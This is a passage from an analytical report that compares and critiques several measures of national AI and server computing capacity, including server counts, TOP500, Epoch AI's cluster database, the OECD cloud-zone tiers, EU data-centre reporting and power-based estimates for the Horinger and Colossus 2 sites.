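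The forecasts are unstable. Between the two editions, the forecast for annual growth in server revenue fell from 29% to 17% for the United Arab Emirates, from 19% to 9% for Brazil and from 25% to 3% for Mexico. If the forecast for units had not changed, Mexico's ratio would have fallen by almost nine-tenths in the same year that its installed servers increased by 39.6%.

Forecasts of unit shipments can also be inconsistent. *Cloud and Data Center Market Snapshot* (2026), from Omdia's parent company, TechTarget, charts world server shipments rising from 14.4 million in 2025 to 15.9 million in 2026. That is a 10.4% increase, but the accompanying text forecasts 12%. If revenue grew by 30%, the ratio of revenue growth to unit growth would be 2.9 using the chart and 2.5 using the text.

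### Whether the British fall was stagnation

The Tony Blair Institute attributes the UK's loss of 250,000 servers to building data centres too slowly, largely because of the planning system. It considers consolidation a less likely explanation, because the UK's ratio of 3.11 is far below those of Switzerland, Ireland and the Netherlands.

The institute treats Japan differently from the UK. Japan lost 200,000 servers and its ratio of 3.75 is also far below 10, but the institute thinks consolidation probably explains part of the loss. If both countries had forecast revenue growth of 10%, Japan's unit growth would be 2.7% and the UK's 3.2%. Half a percentage point in a five-year forecast is a very small difference for distinguishing modernisation from decline, and the institute gives no threshold. It also attributes China's fall to investment in AI servers, without giving a ratio for China in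 the text.

The ratio also covers the wrong period, since it is about the next five years and the UK's installed total had already fallen. In a market with growing revenue, a positive ratio means that forecasters expect British unit sales to rise, which has little bearing on why the total had just fallen.

The institute's figures on construction are better evidence. The UK added 127 megawatts of data-centre power in 2024, compared with 274 in Germany, 189 in Japan and 161 in Finland, which has less than a tenth of Britain's population. These figures show that Britain was building slowly, but they don't rule out that it was also consolidating its servers. The institute itself says that shortages of space and power push countries to replace many servers with a few, and it reports that the British queue for grid connections stretches to the late 2030s. Slow building may therefore have been a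 cause of consolidation.

Other possible explanations are more mundane. If Omdia estimates the installed base from past shipments and an assumed lifetime, as Berkeley Lab does, shortening a five-year lifetime by five months would lower an otherwise steady total by about 8%. British companies may also have closed their own server rooms and rented cloud services from data centres in Ireland or the Netherlands. The capacity located in the UK would then fall, while the capacity British companies could use stayed the same or grew.

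The ratio therefore cannot support the claim of stagnation, though the claim may still be partly true. Counts of AI servers in Britain in both years would be a much better test. They would show whether British AI capacity had shrunk, though even a rise would not prove that AI servers had replaced the lost machines. Omdia might be able to supply the counts, since its *Data Center Server Tracker* covers the adoption of servers with AI co-processors.

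### The institute's later measures

The institute's later papers on AI infrastructure use other measures. *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) gives British capacity as about 1.8 gigawatts of electrical power, or 3% of the world's computing power, much of it not optimised for AI. It cites the 2024 report's figures on data-centre building, but not its server counts. *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out*, from the CITP, a British trade policy research centre, puts the UK at about 2.0 gigawatts across 348 sites at the end of 2025. The two estimates may not cover the same sites, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of growth.

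The institute now compares countries using data on AI supercomputers instead of servers, which makes the United States' lead over China much larger. In the 2023 report, the United States had 1.9 times as many servers as China. In the 2025 paper, it has about five times as much AI supercomputer capacity, with about 75% of the world total compared with about 15% for China.

The institute is not consistent about what that 75% means. In 2025 it wrote that the United States "owns" this share of AI supercomputers. Its 2026 paper, *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, states that the United States hosts about 75% of all AI computing capacity, which refers to location instead of ownership and covers a much larger set of machines. The 2026 paper mentions the 2023 and 2024 editions of *State of Compute Access* but no later one, so the institute had probably not repeated the server count by then.

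### What server counts still measure

Server counts remain useful for estimating electricity demand because even old servers that are useless for AI draw power. *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) shows that the International Energy Agency bases its estimates on server shipments and IDC's data, much as Berkeley Lab does. The model still needs to separate AI servers from ordinary ones because they draw very different amounts of power.

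The counts are also a fair guide to ordinary digital capacity, such as the machines available for government records, banking and websites. The 25.8% increase in sub-Saharan Africa is probably best read as growth in this kind of capacity. The Tony Blair Institute says the region is buying large numbers of cheaper, less advanced servers, which may help local online services a lot but be of very little use for training AI models. The region also averages 87 power cuts a year, and the counts do not show how many servers can run without interruption.

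## Lists of known supercomputers: TOP500 and Epoch AI's cluster data

A list of the largest machines avoids the main fault of server counts because it leaves out ordinary servers and gives each system's speed. The two well-known public lists are TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that grew out of scientific computing, and Epoch AI's database of AI clusters. Adding up the machines listed in each country doesn't give a reliable national total, because both lists miss most of the world's AI hardware.

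### How TOP500 works

TOP500 has come out twice a year since 1993, and entry is voluntary. An owner who wants a place runs a test program called High Performance Linpack (HPL) and sends in the result. The program solves n linear equations with n unknowns, which takes about ⅔n³ operations, so the score is roughly:

HPL score = ⅔n³ ÷ running time in seconds

The owner chooses n, the number of unknowns. With 25 million unknowns, the job takes about 10²² operations. LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the ranking since June 2026, would finish it in about 80 minutes at its record rate of 2.198 exaFLOPS. That rate is about 80% of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The operations all use 64-bit numbers.

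Researchers use TOP500 to compare countries because it is free, goes back three decades and gives a speed measured on the same test for every machine. They also had few alternatives. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) note in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that earlier studies of supercomputers relied on TOP500 alone.

Adding up speeds gives a different result from counting machines. CDRinfo reported that in late 2019 China had 227 of the 500 machines on the TOP500 list and the United States had 118 (24%). But the American machines were larger on average, so they accounted for 37.8% of the list's total performance.

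### A study of inequality in supercomputing

Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, used the list from 1995 to 2024 to study how unequally countries share supercomputers. Their measure was the mean log deviation:

MLD = the average, over all countries, of ln(average capacity ÷ the country's capacity)

The inequality measure is zero when all countries have the same capacity and rises as capacity becomes more unequal. The paper found that capacity was concentrated in a handful of countries and that emerging economies had very little. Countries with more accumulated capacity also published more breakthrough papers combining AI with supercomputing, defined as papers that were among the 1% most cited and introduced a term that others later used. The paper acknowledges that it cannot show cause and effect, since the strongest institutions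 may have adopted the technology first.

The MLD is sensitive to machines that owners do not list. If two countries list 9 and 1 exaFLOPS, the MLD is 0.51. If the second country really has 4 exaFLOPS, the true MLD is 0.08. Unlisted machines in a country that already has a lot of capacity would make the world look more equal than it is. The MLD is also undefined if any value is zero, so analysts have to leave out a country with no listed machines or invent a value for it.

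TOP500 is a reasonable source for a study of science, since public research centres disclose more about their machines than companies do. It is a weaker guide to AI. In Bianchini and colleagues' data, only about 1% of AI papers in 2024 acknowledged using high-performance computing. Their search missed about a third of such papers, but correcting for this would raise the share to only about 1.5%.

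### Why the list misses AI capacity

Companies own most of the largest AI clusters and have little reason to enter them in the TOP500. Pilz and colleagues point out that running the benchmark takes up engineers and machines that could be training or running AI models. Companies also prefer that competitors not know how many systems they have.

In March 2025, Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, had 200,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, with a combined 64-bit peak of about 13 exaFLOPS. That is nearly five times LineShine's peak, so Colossus would probably have ranked first even on a test designed for science. But it is not one of the five machines on the list that have ever passed one exaFLOPS.

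Some public machines are missing too. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) reports that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois and China's national laboratories are among those that boycott the list.

Chinese owners stopped entering new systems in 2022. Pilz and colleagues presume that they wanted to avoid the scrutiny and American sanctions that had often followed earlier announcements. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) still described China as having several unlisted exaFLOPS-class machines. LineShine's entry the following June ended what *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (James, 2026) called years of Chinese absence. It was the first machine in China to lead the list since 2017, but nobody outside China knows how many others remain unlisted.

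The bigger problem for measuring AI capacity is that HPL, the list's benchmark, tests 64-bit performance. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle, one of the few large company clusters on the list, with Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. Eagle's HPL score is only about 1.3 times Fugaku's, but its 8-bit peak is nearly seven times as high.

LineShine has no GPUs either. TOP500 (2026) lists it with 13,789,440 cores in 304-core processors, or about 45,000 CPUs. A related test, HPL-MxP, is closer to AI workloads because it allows lower-precision numbers for much of the calculation. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) reports that the American El Capitan leads that test with 16.7 exaFLOPS, about nine times its ordinary HPL score of 1.809 exaFLOPS. LineShine's first place in TOP500 is therefore poor evidence that China leads in AI hardware.

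The gap has also been widening. The fastest machine on TOP500 became about 1.45 times faster each year between 1994 and 2023, while the leading AI clusters became 2.5 times faster each year between 2019 and 2025.

### The "6,000 times" report

In April 2026, China's industry ministry announced that the country had 1,882 exaFLOPS of AI computing power. The Star's article *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* compared this figure with the Chinese machines on TOP500 and suggested that China might have a huge amount of hidden computing power.

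The comparison implies that China's listed machines totaled about 0.31 exaFLOPS. The report also warned that the two figures were not directly comparable, because the ministry counts simpler operations on shorter numbers. It estimated that the ministry's 1,882 exaFLOPS would be 120 to 230 exaFLOPS by TOP500's standard. Two months later, LineShine entered the list and raised China's listed total to about 2.5 exaFLOPS. The table shows how many times larger the ministry's figure is in each case.

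| Ministry's figure | Listed total before LineShine (0.31) | Listed total with LineShine (2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,882 exaFLOPS, as announced | 6,000 times | 750 times |
| 120 to 230 exaFLOPS, converted to 64-bit | 380 to 730 times | 50 to 90 times |

One new entry cut the ratio to one-eighth of its earlier value, although the ministry's figure was unchanged. Converting the number format cuts it by a further factor of 8 to 16. This conversion is rough, because some AI chips have almost no 64-bit circuits and would do much worse on HPL than the conversion implies.

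The rest of the gap comes mainly from coverage. The ministry tried to count a whole country's AI computing power, while TOP500 listed a few Chinese machines whose owners had chosen to enter them. Applying the same method to the United States would also show a dark pool. Colossus was publicly known, and it alone had a 16-bit peak of about 200 exaFLOPS in March 2025, about 110 times El Capitan's HPL score.

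The headline's "current estimates" is also misleading, because TOP500 was never an estimate of China's AI capacity. IDC had estimated that capacity at 725 exaFLOPS of 16-bit performance at the end of 2024, a figure Pilz and colleagues cite. The ministry's figure is 2.6 times as large, and a little over a year of rapid building could largely explain the difference.

### How Epoch AI found clusters

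Pilz and colleagues built Epoch AI's database because no public list of AI clusters existed. A system qualified if it had AI chips on a single campus and, when it began operating, at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI cluster. The database uses theoretical peak performance without sparsity, so owners don't have to run a test.

The researchers searched Google for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", taking 12 days of results at a time from 2019 to early 2025. They also ran searches country by country. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages, and GPT-4o extracted the names of possible clusters and their chip counts from these pages. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates, which the researchers checked by hand.

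Epoch AI added systems from other sources, including TOP500. TOP500 gives the number of accelerator cores, so Epoch AI divided this by the number of cores in each chip to get a chip count. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China.

The analysis used only 470 of the full database's 825 entries. It excluded 113 planned systems, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might have been spread over several sites, 15 that were too uncertain and 99 that failed the entry rules or had other problems. Totals calculated from the unfiltered data will be very different.

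By their own estimate, the database covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI cluster performance. The coverage also varies a lot:

| Group | Share in the database |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s and H200s | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300X chips | 18% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
| Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market | about 2% |
| Meta's chips | 43% |
| Apple's chips | 0% |

Different incentives to disclose explain this pattern. Nvidia and AMD want to advertise their customers' big projects, while Google mostly used its TPUs in its own data centres and had little reason to announce them. Chinese owners might not want American officials to know which chips they have.

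According to *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese systems in its public data and rounds their figures to one significant digit. It does this to protect its sources, since some Chinese web pages disappeared or were replaced with malware after foreign reports cited them.

Changes in coverage can also look like growth. China's 16-bit total in the database rose 3.5-fold during 2024, but IDC's estimate for the whole country rose only 1.7-fold. The database's coverage rose from 10% to 20% of IDC's figure, so about half of the apparent growth came from counting a larger share of the machines.

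### Why China has 13% or 21% of the American total

Pilz and colleagues give national totals for March 2025 in two units. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| | H100e | 16-bit exaFLOPS | H100e as share of US | 16-bit as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 850,000 | 910 | 100% | 100% |
| China | 110,000 | 190 | 13% | 21% |
| European Union | 50,000 | 56 | 6% | 6% |

The European share is about the same in H100 equivalents and 16-bit FLOP/s, but China's is much larger in 16-bit FLOP/s. This is because the paper calculates H100 equivalents by dividing each system's performance in the shortest format its chips support (32, 16 or 8 bits) by the H100's 8-bit rate.

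An H100 does 989 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 with 8-bit numbers, so it counts as exactly one. Now take a chip with the same 16-bit rate but no support for 8-bit numbers:

989 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.5 H100e

The two chips are equally fast at 16-bit work, but the second counts for half as much.

Dividing each country's total 16-bit performance by its total H100e shows how common this is. American systems have about 1,070 TFLOP/s of 16-bit performance per H100e, close to the 989 of an H100. Chinese systems have about 1,730, much closer to the 1,979 expected if no chip had an 8-bit mode. If every chip either doubles its speed at 8 bits or gains nothing, systems credited with no 8-bit speed-up provide about 85% of China's 16-bit performance and about 15% of the United States'.

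Pilz and colleagues report that Chinese announcements often leave out the chip model and the number format. Some systems may therefore count for half only because nobody published their 8-bit speed, so the share of Chinese hardware that cannot use 8-bit numbers may be lower than 85%.

For a developer who trains in 16-bit numbers, 21% is the fairer share. For one who trains in 8-bit numbers, the share is closer to 13%, provided that the missing 8-bit figures reflect missing hardware. The paper states that the United States has "almost 9 times" China's performance, but the columns give ratios of 7.7 in H100e and 4.8 in 16-bit FLOP/s.

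### How a partial sample became "75% of the world"

The best-known number from the database is the American share. In their abstract, Pilz and colleagues write that the United States accounts for about 75% of the total performance "in our dataset", and China for 15%. In their conclusion, they apply the 75% figure to global AI supercomputer performance, not just to the systems in the dataset.

The data's web page, *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), also gives the United States about three-quarters of global cluster performance, although a disclaimer at the top puts coverage at 10% to 20%. Bianchini and colleagues then repeated the 75% as a share of global AI supercomputing power, without the disclaimer. The Tony Blair Institute also turned the figure into a claim about ownership, although it describes where 470 known systems were located.

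The 75% figure could still be about right. Pilz and colleagues believe their sample is broadly representative by country, and they estimate that it covers similar proportions of American and Chinese capacity. But they could check their sample's coverage of total performance only for China, because they found no reliable national total for any other country.

Small differences in coverage between countries would affect their shares of the total. If the database includes 10% of American capacity, 20% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's, the true American share is 84%. If it instead includes 20% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese capacity, the American share is 63%. Both cases are within the paper's range for coverage.

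These shares also depend on the number format, since the 75% is for 16-bit performance. If the remaining countries' systems resemble the European Union's, the American share in H100e would be about 80% and China's about 10%.

A single machine can also change a country's share. Without Colossus, the American share of the 16-bit total would fall from 75% to 70%. China's share had reached about 40% at the start of 2022, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether that was real or a result of finding so few systems.

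### The ranking that put the United Arab Emirates second

In August 2025 the newspaper The National reported that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia were among the world's top three "AI superpowers" (Combs, 2025). The article drew on *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by TRG Datacenters, a data-centre company in Texas. The ranking used 746 clusters from Epoch AI's database and ordered countries by their total H100e.

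The ranking gave the UAE 23.1 million H100e from about 188,000 chips. The table compares this with some other countries. The American and South Korean chip counts come from a repost on the chart-sharing site Voronoi (2025). An asterisk marks a derived figure.

| | H100e | Chips | H100e per chip* | Megawatts | H100e per megawatt* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million | 5.7 million | 7 | 19,800 | 2,000 |
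| UAE | 23.1 million | 188,000 | 123 | 6,400 | 3,600 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 54,000 | 133 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 20,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 1,700 |
| France | 2.4 million | 989,000 | 2.4 | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| China | 400,000 | 629,000 | 0.6 | 289 | 1,400 |

No chip is equivalent to 123 H100s. Nvidia's Blackwell, its newest generation in 2025, is equivalent to about 2.5, and Rubin, from 2026, to about nine. The American average of seven was also impossible for hardware running in 2025.

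TRG Datacenters does not state whether it included planned sites, but the power figures leave little doubt that it did. Eight clusters totalling 6,400 megawatts would average 800 megawatts each, while the most powerful AI cluster in the world that March, Colossus, needed about 300. In May, The National (2025) had itself described the UAE's five-gigawatt campus as a plan, and it is hard to see how the country could reach 6,400 megawatts without it.

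Planned sites probably also explain the strange chip ratios. According to Epoch AI's documentation, when the researchers know a future site's power supply but not its chips, they sometimes estimate its performance from the power. For sites several years away, they assume that chips will become 1.26 times more efficient each year. Such an entry could add millions of H100e to a country's total without adding any chips. The ranking would then have divided the performance of future data centres by the number of chips already announced.

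The figure of 23 million would be less absurd as a forecast. The National reported that the finished campus could hold about 2.5 million GPUs, which would equal roughly 22 million H100e if they were all Rubins. But the ranking presented 23 million as the UAE's computing power in 2025.

The systems in the database that were operating in March 2025 had a little over one million H100e in total. The UAE and all other countries outside the United States, China and the European Union probably had fewer than 100,000 of these combined. The UAE's supposed 23.1 million would have exceeded the whole world's capacity even a year later, which *Largest AI Data Center* puts at 20.2 million H100e at the end of March 2026.

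Including plans also explains why China ranked seventh, below India and France, when it was second among systems already running. Gulf governments and American companies announce giant projects years in advance, while Chinese owners publish much less, so counting plans favors countries that announce more.

Later versions added errors. Voronoi attributed China's low score to older processors and converted the ten countries' total of 79 million H100 equivalents into "about 79 exaflops". At 16-bit precision, the correct figure is about 78,000 exaFLOPS, about a thousand times more. In 2026 Voronoi repeated the 79 million figure, credited it to Epoch AI and described the ten countries as operating all the clusters.

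### The state of both lists in late 2026

LineShine kept first place in the TOP500 edition of 16 November 2026. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (Shilov, 2026) reports that this edition had the fewest new systems in 33 years, as AI data centres take the new hardware. The edition a year earlier had 45 new systems. The list is therefore becoming a less complete record of new large machines while companies are building more of them.

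Epoch AI has stopped maintaining its cluster database. Its *AI data centers* page shows the last update as 13 March 2026, and its *GPU clusters* page marks the dataset as deprecated. The totals for March 2025 are too old to use as current figures because the leading clusters had been growing 2.5-fold a year.

In its place, Epoch AI tracks individual AI data centres through satellite images, building permits and public documents. This shows whether a site exists, which would have caught the UAE error. The new database covered about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, or 5.2 million H100e. But it concentrates on the largest sites, most of which belong to a few American companies, so country totals from it would probably overstate the American share.

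## Counting cloud regions and data-centre power in OECD and EU statistics

Lists of supercomputers depend heavily on what owners choose to announce. The OECD instead uses cloud companies' catalogues to find which kinds of AI chip customers can rent in each country. EU law requires data-centre operators to submit reports, which show how much electrical power the computers in each country need. Neither dataset gives the amount of AI computing capacity in each country.

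### The OECD's count of cloud zones

A cloud company rents out the computers in its data centres. It groups the data centres into regions, such as Ireland or Tokyo, and each region contains one or more availability zones. A zone consists of one or more data centres and is the smallest location a customer can choose. Customers' software can look up which machines the company offers in each zone.

In its blueprint, the OECD held that no country had data on its own AI computing capacity. It then worked with Oxford researchers on a way to get some. The method in Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues' *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025) counts cloud regions and records which accelerators each one offers. The OECD has since automated the work and moved from regions to zones. It retrieves each company's list of zones, then the machines on offer in each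 zone and the accelerators inside them. It sorts the accelerator models into four tiers by the work they can do:

| Tier | Training | Fine-tuning | Running models | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | Nvidia A100, H100 and B300; Google TPU v7 |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | Nvidia A10, V100 and L4 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | Nvidia T4; Amazon Inferentia2 |
| 4 | no | no | no | Nvidia Tesla P100 and M60 |

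(Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a particular use.) A zone takes the tier of the best accelerator it offers, and zones with no accelerator form a fifth group. The OECD then calculates shares for each country:

share of zones in a tier = the country's zones in that tier ÷ all the country's zones

This share describes the mix of zones inside a country, and a reader could easily mistake it for the country's share of the world's capacity.

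A pilot study in 2023 found 187 cloud regions from six providers in 39 economies. The OECD reports that 101 of the regions were in its member countries. Thirteen members had cloud accelerators capable of training advanced models, and four more had only accelerators suited to running them. The six providers offered no AI accelerators in the other 21 members, which make up more than half of the OECD.

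The current data cover Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the smaller European firm Exoscale. The providers have changed since the pilot, and a region that counted once may now count as three zones. A rise in a country's total since 2023 could come entirely from these changes, and the OECD advises caution in comparing versions.

### Why the presence of a chip is not a quantity

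One zone may hold a hundred H100s and another a hundred thousand, and the OECD puts both in Tier 1. Two invented countries show how badly this can mislead:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Zones | 3 | 4 |
| Zones offering H100s | 3 | 1 |
| Share of zones in Tier 1 | 100% | 25% |
| H100s in each of those zones | 100 | 100,000 |
| Total H100s | 300 | 100,000 |

Country A leads on both the number and the share of Tier 1 zones, but Country B has 333 times as many chips. If a cloud company put a single H100 server in each of Country B's other zones, Country B's Tier 1 share would rise from 25% to 100% with almost no change in its capacity.

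Chips in the same tier can also differ greatly in speed. Tier 1 includes both the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, and the B300, which does about eight times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second. The OECD's list also puts Google's old TPU v3 in both Tier 1 and Tier 2, presumably by mistake.

The method covers only public clouds, so it leaves out government supercomputers and the private clusters in which companies train many of the largest models. It also leaves out some large cloud companies, though the OECD plans to add Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave, an American company that specialises in renting out AI chips. The American figures therefore exclude the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, and the Chinese figures exclude Huawei's large site at Horinger.

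For some purposes this matters little. A university or a small company needs to know whether it can rent a few H100s nearby, under its own country's laws, and rarely needs to know how many the country has. A catalogue comes close to showing whether it can rent them, though a listed chip may be sold out or too expensive. The data are also cheap to collect, and anyone with an ordinary customer account can repeat the queries.

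Counting cloud zones can also show who controls the capacity on offer. *AI Compute Sovereignty* did this for nine providers with about 70% of the world market. But a zone count can only show how many places depend on a foreign supplier, not what share of a country's computing does.

### What data-centre operators report to the EU

Unlike the OECD, the EU has the legal power to demand figures. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to operators of data centres whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, about what 50 servers with eight H100s each would need. The first reports were due in September 2024. Operators now report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year, with a separate report for each location.

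The regulation lists 24 indicators, of which 18 concern energy, water, heat and the building, and 4 concern data traffic. The other two are storage capacity, in petabytes, and "ICT capacity for servers" (C_SERV), which at first looks like the official measure of computing capacity that other sources lack.

The regulation defines C_SERV as "the sum of the SERT active state performance or equivalent for all servers". SERT, the Server Efficiency Rating Tool, is a benchmark that runs standard jobs on a server's CPUs, memory and storage. Operators normally take the score from the manufacturer's declaration, but they may also use a table that gives a score for each CPU part number.

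The regulation does not mention accelerators. Under the CPU table, a server with eight H100s would get the same score as one with the same CPUs and no accelerators, though it could do hundreds of times as much AI arithmetic. The words "or equivalent" might allow a score that included accelerators, but the regulation does not require one. C_SERV therefore measures general-purpose computing, and does so better than a server count because it gives faster machines more weight.

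The C_SERV figure is also incomplete. Operators need only include servers installed since the regulation took effect in June 2024, and they state what percentage of the computer-room floor the figure covers. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish a C_SERV total. National governments can see the reports from their own territory and the Commission can see all of them, but both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential.

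The nearest thing to a capacity figure that the public gets is installed IT power, in total for each country and for the EU. This is the sum of the rated power demand of all servers, storage and network equipment. It has some quirks:

- An operator who can't work out the equipment's demand may report the maximum load that the building can support, so some totals will include empty space.
- If capacity changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. A site that grows from 20 to 100 megawatts at the end of June reports 60.
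- AI machines and ordinary ones go into the same total. A megawatt of bank servers counts the same as a megawatt of H100s.

These choices make sense for a law about energy efficiency. A draft from March 2026, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), would grade data centres from A to G by power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total energy used by the data centre ÷ energy used by its computing equipment

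A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20% to the energy used by the computing equipment. Under the draft, a data centre with that PUE would get a B whether its servers were training a model or almost idle. Industry analysts at Uptime Intelligence similarly object in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) that the label does not address the efficiency of the computing equipment itself.

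### Converting megawatts to computing power

Electrical power is a useful measure largely because outsiders can estimate it. Nearly all the electricity computers use becomes heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is often on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), researchers prefer to start from the number and type of chips and multiply by the power each chip's server draws. If they don't know the chips, they often work back from the cooling equipment. They expect about 80% of their estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site they put at 170 megawatts would usually have between about 120 and 240.

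A data centre's reported megawatts may refer to IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or to total facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI converts between them using power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total facility power to IT power, at peak load. It usually uses 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. An announced "1,000-megawatt data centre" has 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment if the figure is IT power, but about 710 to 830 megawatts if it is total facility power. Both figures describe capacity, and actual power use may be lower.

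The conversion to computing power is a multiplication:

H100e = IT megawatts × chips per megawatt × H100e per chip

The last two terms depend on the chip. A faster chip usually draws more electricity, so each megawatt can run fewer chips, but the gain in speed may be much larger than the increase in power use.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November 2026 Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study of one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of three groups of nearly identical buildings. They left out one group because it had very little cooling equipment and they judged that it was unlikely to house powerful AI chips. They checked the remaining four buildings for signs of operation, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" that indicate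 moving fan blades, and concluded that three were running.

The images could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time and assumed four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equal to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The comparison is with Colossus 2 in Memphis, which xAI began and SpaceX now owns. The table's figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*, and from Cottier and Bye. An asterisk marks a derived figure.

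| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as share of Colossus 2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power, megawatts | 170 | 946 | 18% |
| Chips | 113,000 | 440,000* | 26% |
| H100e | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7% |
| Chips per megawatt* | 665 | 465 | |
| H100e per chip* | 0.72 | 2.5 | |
| H100e per megawatt* | 480 | 1,180 | |

Horinger has about a quarter of Colossus 2's chips and almost a fifth of its power, but only 7% of its computing capacity. Comparing the two sites by megawatts would therefore overestimate Horinger's relative capacity about 2.5-fold. Horinger has more chips per megawatt, but each of Colossus 2's Nvidia chips does about 3.5 times as much arithmetic as one of Horinger's Huawei chips. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in performance and efficiency to US export controls.

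The 7% is uncertain. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the confidence interval for Horinger gives it a share of 3% to 13%. Even 13% is less than its share of the power. The evidence on Colossus 2 is better, because SpaceX gave chip counts and power figures in a securities filing. Epoch AI inferred Horinger's chips from the building and from sales, so the figure of 480 H100e per megawatt largely reflects its own assumptions about what is in the racks.

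Horinger also shows how one site can have several correct power figures. Cottier and Bye put the four buildings at 286 megawatts, but that is the most the buildings could support. On its page for the site, Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, which lowers the figure to about 216 megawatts. The three buildings that are running account for 170 megawatts of that. Dividing 81,000 H100e by 286 megawatts would make the chips look much less efficient than Epoch AI believes they are.

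Computing capacity per megawatt varies even more with other hardware. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building to open in 2028 with Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, adding 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e. Nvidia's 100-megawatt design with 40,000 Rubin GPUs is at the other extreme. The last column shows how much computing capacity each would provide with 100 megawatts, assuming Nvidia's figure is for IT power.

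| Hardware | H100e per megawatt | H100e from 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT (projected) | 270 | 27,000 |
| Ascend 910C and 910B | 480 | 48,000 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,180 | 118,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 3,500 | 350,000 |

The same electrical capacity can therefore provide thirteen times as much computing power in one country as in another, and ordinary servers would provide almost none. These figures are for 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the Rubin design would provide about 1,600 H100e per megawatt.

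Differences between chips can also change the ranking of the largest American sites. In November 2026 the data centre with the most electrical capacity was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. It had about 1,037 megawatts, 10% more than Colossus 2, but Colossus 2 had more computing power. New Carlisle uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, which evidently provide fewer H100e per megawatt.

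Data-centre power in megawatts is better for setting an upper limit on a country's computing capacity than for estimating it. A country cannot run more chips than its power supply allows, and a large new power connection is hard to hide.

### The proposal for 15% of world capacity

On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint with ten initiatives for 2030. One is "boosting Europe's compute capacity to 15% of global share", according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), which gives no unit. The headline of Cuomo's *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (2026) attributes the target to the Commission, but the Commission has only promised to review the recommendations.

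In September, a group that included the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had already proposed the same share by the same year, as reported in Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one...* (2026). Their target was for "AI computing capacity", whereas EUbusiness refers only to "compute capacity", which could include ordinary servers.

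The choice of unit could decide whether Europe succeeds. Suppose that Europe reaches 15% of the world's AI megawatts, but its chips do half as much arithmetic per megawatt as those elsewhere. Its share of computing power would then be:

15 × 1 ÷ (15 × 1 + 85 × 2) ≈ 8%

If Europe had 15% of data-centre power and its chips were twice as efficient as those elsewhere, its share of computing capacity would be 26%. The 15% target also needs to specify whether capacity is counted by location or by owner. An American company's data centre in Ireland would add to Europe's share if counted by location, but not if counted by owner. The result also depends on whether "Europe" means only the EU or also includes Britain, Norway and Switzerland.

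Europe would be starting from a low level. The EU had about 5% of the total 16-bit performance of the AI clusters in Epoch AI's database in March 2025. In November 2026, Fabrice Pothier, head of the consultancy Rasmussen Global, also estimated Europe's share at barely 5% (EconoTimes, *Europe Accounts for Barely 5% of What Is Available, Pothier Says*, 2026). His estimate may come from the same database, since its shares have circulated widely.

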